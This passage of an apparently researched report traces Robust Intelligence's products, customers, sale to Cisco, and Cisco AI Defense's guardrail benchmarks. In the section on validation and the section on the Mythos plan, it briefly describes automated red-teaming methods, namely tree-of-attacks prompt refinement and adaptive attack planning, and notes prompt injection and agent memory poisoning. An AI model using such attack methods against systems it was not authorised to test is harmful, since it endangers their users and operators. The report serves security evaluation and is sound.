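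Cisco kept this part of the pitch after buying the company. Its data sheet for Cisco AI Defense, updated on May 21, 2026, maps the product's findings and protections to the NIST framework, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list (Cisco, 2026). Cisco also extends the claim to AI agents and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

In the data sheet, Cisco promises that automated reports will "simplify compliance" by translating test results into a form "mapped to industry and regulatory standards". It also says that its researchers contribute to the standards, and that this helps customers "stay compliant with new regulations". The data sheet lists three frameworks, all voluntary, and does not mention the EU AI Act.

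## Customers, analysts and the sale to Cisco, 2021 to 2026

JPMorgan Chase turned Robust Intelligence down in late 2019 but eventually became a customer. Bill Coughran, a partner at Sequoia and a former engineering executive at Google, introduced Singer to the bank's head of AI and quantum security after the refusal. The executive thought the bank would need an AI firewall sooner than most people expected, and told Singer in February 2020 that there would be a budget for it in six months, but the pandemic intervened. According to Warner, the bank returned soon after the company delivered its software to Expedia. Deloitte, Intuit and the US government followed, in Warner's account, which does not say what the bank bought or what the software found there.

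The company's own customer lists are no more informative, because a name on them could mean anything from a short trial to daily use. In March 2022 the company named PayPal, Expedia, Medtronic, NTT Data and Tokio Marine. By August 2024, Kovacs reported in *Cisco to Acquire AI Security Firm Robust Intelligence*, the names were JPMorgan Chase, IBM, Expedia and Deloitte. Only Expedia is on both lists.

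MongoDB, Pinecone, Datadog and F5 were technology partners that connected their own products to the firewall. This gave them a reason to promote it but does not show that they used it themselves. The unnamed Fortune 100 company is better evidence of use because it extended its contract after the pilot, though outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses in its system were.

### What NTT DATA's "70%" measured

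NTT DATA, a Japanese IT services company, began using RIME in 2020 to check a model that compares trademarks. A user uploads a proposed logo, and the model searches more than 500,000 registered images for similar ones. Stress tests showed that the model handled color changes well, but its results got worse when RIME rotated an image or added certain kinds of visual noise.

RIME then generated a firewall that removed the noise before the model saw the image. The firewall had learned from NTT DATA's own images what clean logos look like, and Robust Intelligence reported that it clearly outperformed a general-purpose noise remover from OpenCV, a free image-processing library. Robust Intelligence's *How NTT DATA Uses RIME to Increase Model Performance by 70%* (2021) credits the firewall with improving the search model's performance "by almost 70%".

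That figure probably refers to searches with corrupted images, since those are the ones the firewall repaired. Robust Intelligence did not say how it measured performance, what the baseline was or how many images it tested. For example, if the model finds the right trademark for 90% of clean images but only 50% of noisy ones, a firewall that raises the second figure to 85% improves it by 70%. If one upload in 20 is noisy, the overall success rate rises only from 88% to just under 90%.

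Intelligent Wave (IWI), which sells fraud detection to Japanese card issuers, used the stress test results to improve FARIS, its service for scoring card payments. It then used RIME again to tune the model for each issuer. Robust Intelligence reported that IWI had "vastly improved" its accuracy but gave no figures, such as how much more fraud the model caught or how many more legitimate payments it blocked.

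A named manager at each company praised the product. NTT DATA is now a seller as well as a user, marketing AI security services built on Cisco AI Defense.

### The Air Force contract

In March 2022, Robust Intelligence (2022) announced a contract "for up to $950,000,000" to eliminate AI risk for the US Air Force. The company was one of many that could compete for future work under a shared $950 million ceiling, according to the official notice from what is now the US Department of War. The work supported Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a plan to link land, sea, air, space and cyber forces. The Air Force added 23 companies to the contract that month and expected the work to run until May 28, 2025 (Edwards, 2022).

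The award therefore allowed Robust Intelligence to bid. The company mentions no order in its announcement, and Warner does not say which part of the US government became a customer.

### Why Robust Intelligence sold

Cisco announced in August 2024 that it intended to buy the company, in which it had already invested, but did not disclose the price. Warner later put the price at $400 million, about nine times the $44 million in funding that Robust Intelligence had announced. Sequoia, which published Warner's profile, was the company's first investor, so it was well placed to know the price but also had an interest in presenting the sale as a success.

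Cisco (2024) added a note to its announcement on September 24 saying it had completed the purchase. Another Cisco page gives the date as October. The September date is more likely to be right because Cisco recorded it at the time.

Singer had received three other offers. Warner reports that Singer saw language models spreading faster than Robust Intelligence could grow, and wanted a larger partner to help it reach more of the businesses using them. A startup had to persuade each customer to send its AI traffic through a new product, but much of that traffic already passed through Cisco's equipment. Singer hoped the firewall could one day protect every AI application running over the internet.

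Cisco bought Robust Intelligence to build its checks into the network and security products Cisco already sold, which would also let Cisco see all of a customer's AI traffic. Warner credits the combination with winning BMW as a customer. BMW wanted help securing Dee, a concept car that uses AI.

### What the analysts' recognition measured

Gartner, a research firm that advises businesses on buying technology, included Robust Intelligence in two reports. The first, its 2023 Market Guide for AI trust, risk and security management, named the company a "representative vendor" in the category of explainability and model monitoring. The label means that a vendor is an example of what the market offers, and it involves no ranking or product testing. Robust Intelligence (2023) welcomed the listing but disliked the category, arguing that monitoring reveals problems only after a model has failed in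 use.

Gartner published the second report, *Cool Vendors for AI Security*, on October 23, 2024, after Cisco had acquired the company. Gartner said the report identified providers with innovative ways of securing AI applications, so it reflects analysts' opinion of how new an approach is, not how well it detects attacks. Cisco's announcement of the report included Gartner's standard disclaimer that it endorses no vendor and that its research consists of opinions, not statements of fact.

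Case (2024), of another research firm, Futurum, wrote in *Cisco Bolsters AI Security with Planned Acquisition of Robust Intelligence* that Cisco's plan to put security checks into the flow of data was notable because so many businesses already used its equipment. Case expected competition to grow and thought Cisco would have to integrate the technology well and explain how it differed from rival products. In January 2025, after a briefing from Cisco, Case (2025) called the company's approach "sound" in *Cisco AI Defense*.

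Both articles disclose that Futurum works or has worked with many technology companies, including those it was writing about, and that Case held no shares in them. These business ties are a reason for caution, but readers can easily judge the argument about Cisco's reach on its merits. The argument is about strategy, and Case did not report testing the software.

Chirag Mehta of Constellation Research was more skeptical. In TechTarget's *Cisco AI cybersecurity launch touts shadow AI defense*, Mehta called the startup's technology unproven in more complex deployments, asked about its false positives and false negatives, and said that Cisco "will have to prove that this thing actually works". About a year later, Cisco quoted Mehta in a press release about new features. There, Mehta described how many kinds of risk the product covers but did not address the earlier questions.

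### What became of the two products

Cisco launched AI Defense in January 2025 and kept the division between testing and protection. The table compares the Robust Intelligence platform, as Cisco described it in October 2024, with the four components in Cisco's May 2026 data sheet. By October 2024, the firewall's function was called AI Protection.

| Robust Intelligence, 2024 | Cisco AI Defense, 2026 | Main additions |
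|---|---|---|
| AI Validation | AI Model and Application Validation | Tests of agents as well as models |
| AI Protection | AI Runtime Protection | Checks on agents' actions and use of tools |
| Model file scanning | AI Supply Chain Risk Management | Scans of whole repositories and tool servers, with risk scores |
| No equivalent | AI Cloud Visibility | Searches of a customer's cloud accounts for unknown models and agents |

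Validation still relied on Robust Intelligence's research. At the launch, Jeetu Patel, Cisco's chief product officer, credited a method called tree of attacks with pruning. An attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, and a second model discards those that stray from the attack's goal. The software sends the rest to the target model, scores the responses and repeats the process with the most promising prompts. Patel said that companies usually took seven to 10 weeks to validate a model and that Cisco could do it in 30 seconds. The faster scan is useful only if it finds most of what the longer review would. In March 2026, Cisco opened the same engine to anyone who signed up, in a self-service version called Explorer Edition (Cisco, 2026).

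The runtime guardrails continued to screen prompts and responses, and Cisco connected them to Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails. AI Defense ran only as a cloud service at launch, but customers can now run the guardrails in their own cloud or data center. Prompts and responses stay there, and Cisco receives only the metadata it needs to manage the system.

Enforcement in the network was the main thing Cisco could add. Cisco built AI Defense into Secure Access, its product for controlling employees' connections to applications, so customers' security teams could apply rules to chatbots that their own developers had not built. However, Case told TechTarget that a determined employee could still use an unapproved chatbot on a personal device without Cisco's software, although AI Defense might keep that person away from sensitive company data.

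**Protection for agents** addresses the risk of excessive agency, which the earlier products did not fully cover. AI Defense inspects traffic that uses the Model Context Protocol, and customers can list which tools an agent may use. An insurer could use the list to keep its chatbot from using a refund tool. Cisco also promises to detect deceptive behavior and attempts to poison an agent's memory, which is harder because the software has to assess what an agent is doing, not just check a list.

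### A test on 80,000 Dutch prompts

In June 2026, ML6, a Belgian AI services company, partly answered Mehta's question about errors by comparing AI Defense with products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) describes a set of about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 37% of them harmful. Most of the harmful prompts were security attacks, such as prompt injections and attempts to get around a policy. The harmless ones included ambiguous requests and realistic user messages. ML6 ran each product at or near its default settings.

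| Product | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Flagged prompts that were harmful | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 73.7% | 0.453 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety and Prompt Shield | 63.8% | 10.9% | 77.6% | 0.700 |
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% | 0.845 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 76.3% | 0.802 |

The F1 score combines the share of harmful prompts caught (recall) with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful (precision). It equals twice their product divided by their sum, so a tool scores well only if both are high. Google's tool caught about 90 more harmful prompts than Cisco's, out of roughly 29,600, but it also flagged about 3,300 more harmless ones. Cisco's tool is therefore the better one on this data, unless a buyer cares almost entirely about catching attacks.

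AI Defense was also the fastest, processing the whole set in about 10 minutes, compared with half an hour for Microsoft, an hour for Google and two hours for Amazon. Sendín cautions that the times depended on ML6's settings and each service's request limits.

Cisco called the benchmark "independent", which is too generous. Two months before publishing it, ML6 (2026) announced that it had joined Cisco's design partner program for AI Defense and would help develop the product. ML6 also uses AI Defense to protect its customers' applications. These ties don't show that the results are wrong, and the published rates are consistent with one another, but results from a tester with no stake in any of the four products would be more convincing.

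Cisco also misread one of the results. Amazon's product had a low F1 score because it missed two-thirds of the attacks. Cisco blamed false alarms, but Amazon's product flagged a smaller share of harmless prompts than the other three.

Real traffic contains far fewer attacks than this test did. In the earlier example of a company that receives 100,000 prompts a day, 100 of them malicious, AI Defense would catch 84 attacks and flag about 8,900 harmless prompts at the rates ML6 measured. Fewer than one in 100 flagged prompts would be an attack. The number of false alarms could be much lower in practice, because ML6 deliberately included difficult cases and customers can adjust the settings.

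Cisco published its own results for nine languages, using about 5,800 to 5,900 conversations in each, roughly 14% of them adversarial. F1 scores ranged from 0.796 in Arabic to 0.860 in Portuguese, and AI Defense wrongly flagged between 2.3% and 5.8% of harmless conversations. Cisco created the correct answers using its own definitions of harm, which it also uses to train its classifiers, so the results probably overstate the product's accuracy. It also reported that 90% of checks finished within 40 milliseconds and 99% within 250. Robust Intelligence had not included latency figures like these in its advertising.

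Cisco argued that the false positive rate would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer. But the rate is the share of harmless traffic wrongly flagged, so rarer attacks alone would not lower it. It would fall only if everyday conversations were easier to judge than the test conversations, which Cisco had chosen to resemble everyday business use. Even at 2.3%, the company in the example would see about 2,300 false alarms a day.

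Both evaluations measured the guardrails, not how many of a model's weaknesses the validation product finds or how reliably AI Defense stops an agent from misusing a tool.

### User reviews

AI Defense had about 400 to 500 customers in November 2026, but few have reviewed it publicly. *Cisco AI Defense*, a page on Gartner's user review site, shows an average of 4.7 out of 5 from 13 ratings. Ten of the ratings were five stars, two were four and one was three. The dated reviews shown there are all from between September 4 and October 1, 2025, so someone may have invited the reviewers as a group.

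Several reviewers still called the product the Robust Intelligence platform. One particularly liked that the automated red teaming needed no manual setup. Others complained about complex installation, hard-to-follow documentation, thin reports and the extra work of connecting AI Defense to other companies' products. The last complaint matters most for a buyer without much Cisco equipment, because the product's fit with Cisco's network was a large part of the case for the acquisition. None of the reviews on display gives an error rate. One favorable reviewer praised the overview of the "entire network's health", which sounds more like a feature of a general network tool than of a guardrail for language models.

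### The plan to add Claude Mythos

On November 9, 2026, Cisco announced that it would add Claude Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic supplies only to approved organizations, to AI Defense's red teaming. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) describes two kinds of test that the product already offers. Standard red teaming runs a broad set of common attacks in minutes. Adaptive red teaming starts from a customer's description of what to look for, such as whether a claims chatbot will reveal another customer's file. It then studies the target, plans attacks, and changes tactics based on the responses. Customers can turn the findings into guardrails.

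Mythos would help with the adaptive tests by devising attacks and writing the prompts that carry them out. A model that is good at this could also do harm, so Cisco plans to give customers no direct access to it. Customers would choose the target and the objective, and Cisco's software would run the test. Each test would need an authorized target and a named operator, and would leave a full record.

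DJ Sampath, who runs Cisco's AI software group, told CRN that no other red teaming service he knew of had such a powerful model. Customers will still need to see whether the model finds weaknesses that the existing tests miss.

Red teaming with Claude Mythos in Cisco's AI Defense is not yet generally available, although some coverage reads as if it were. Narcisi's *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* (2026) reports that the feature is "coming soon for select enterprises" and that wider availability is planned, with dates, scope and regions subject to change. A day after the announcement, Le Monde Informatique's *Cisco et IBM vont intégrer Mythos à leurs outils de cybersécurité* (2026) also described the integration as still in preparation.
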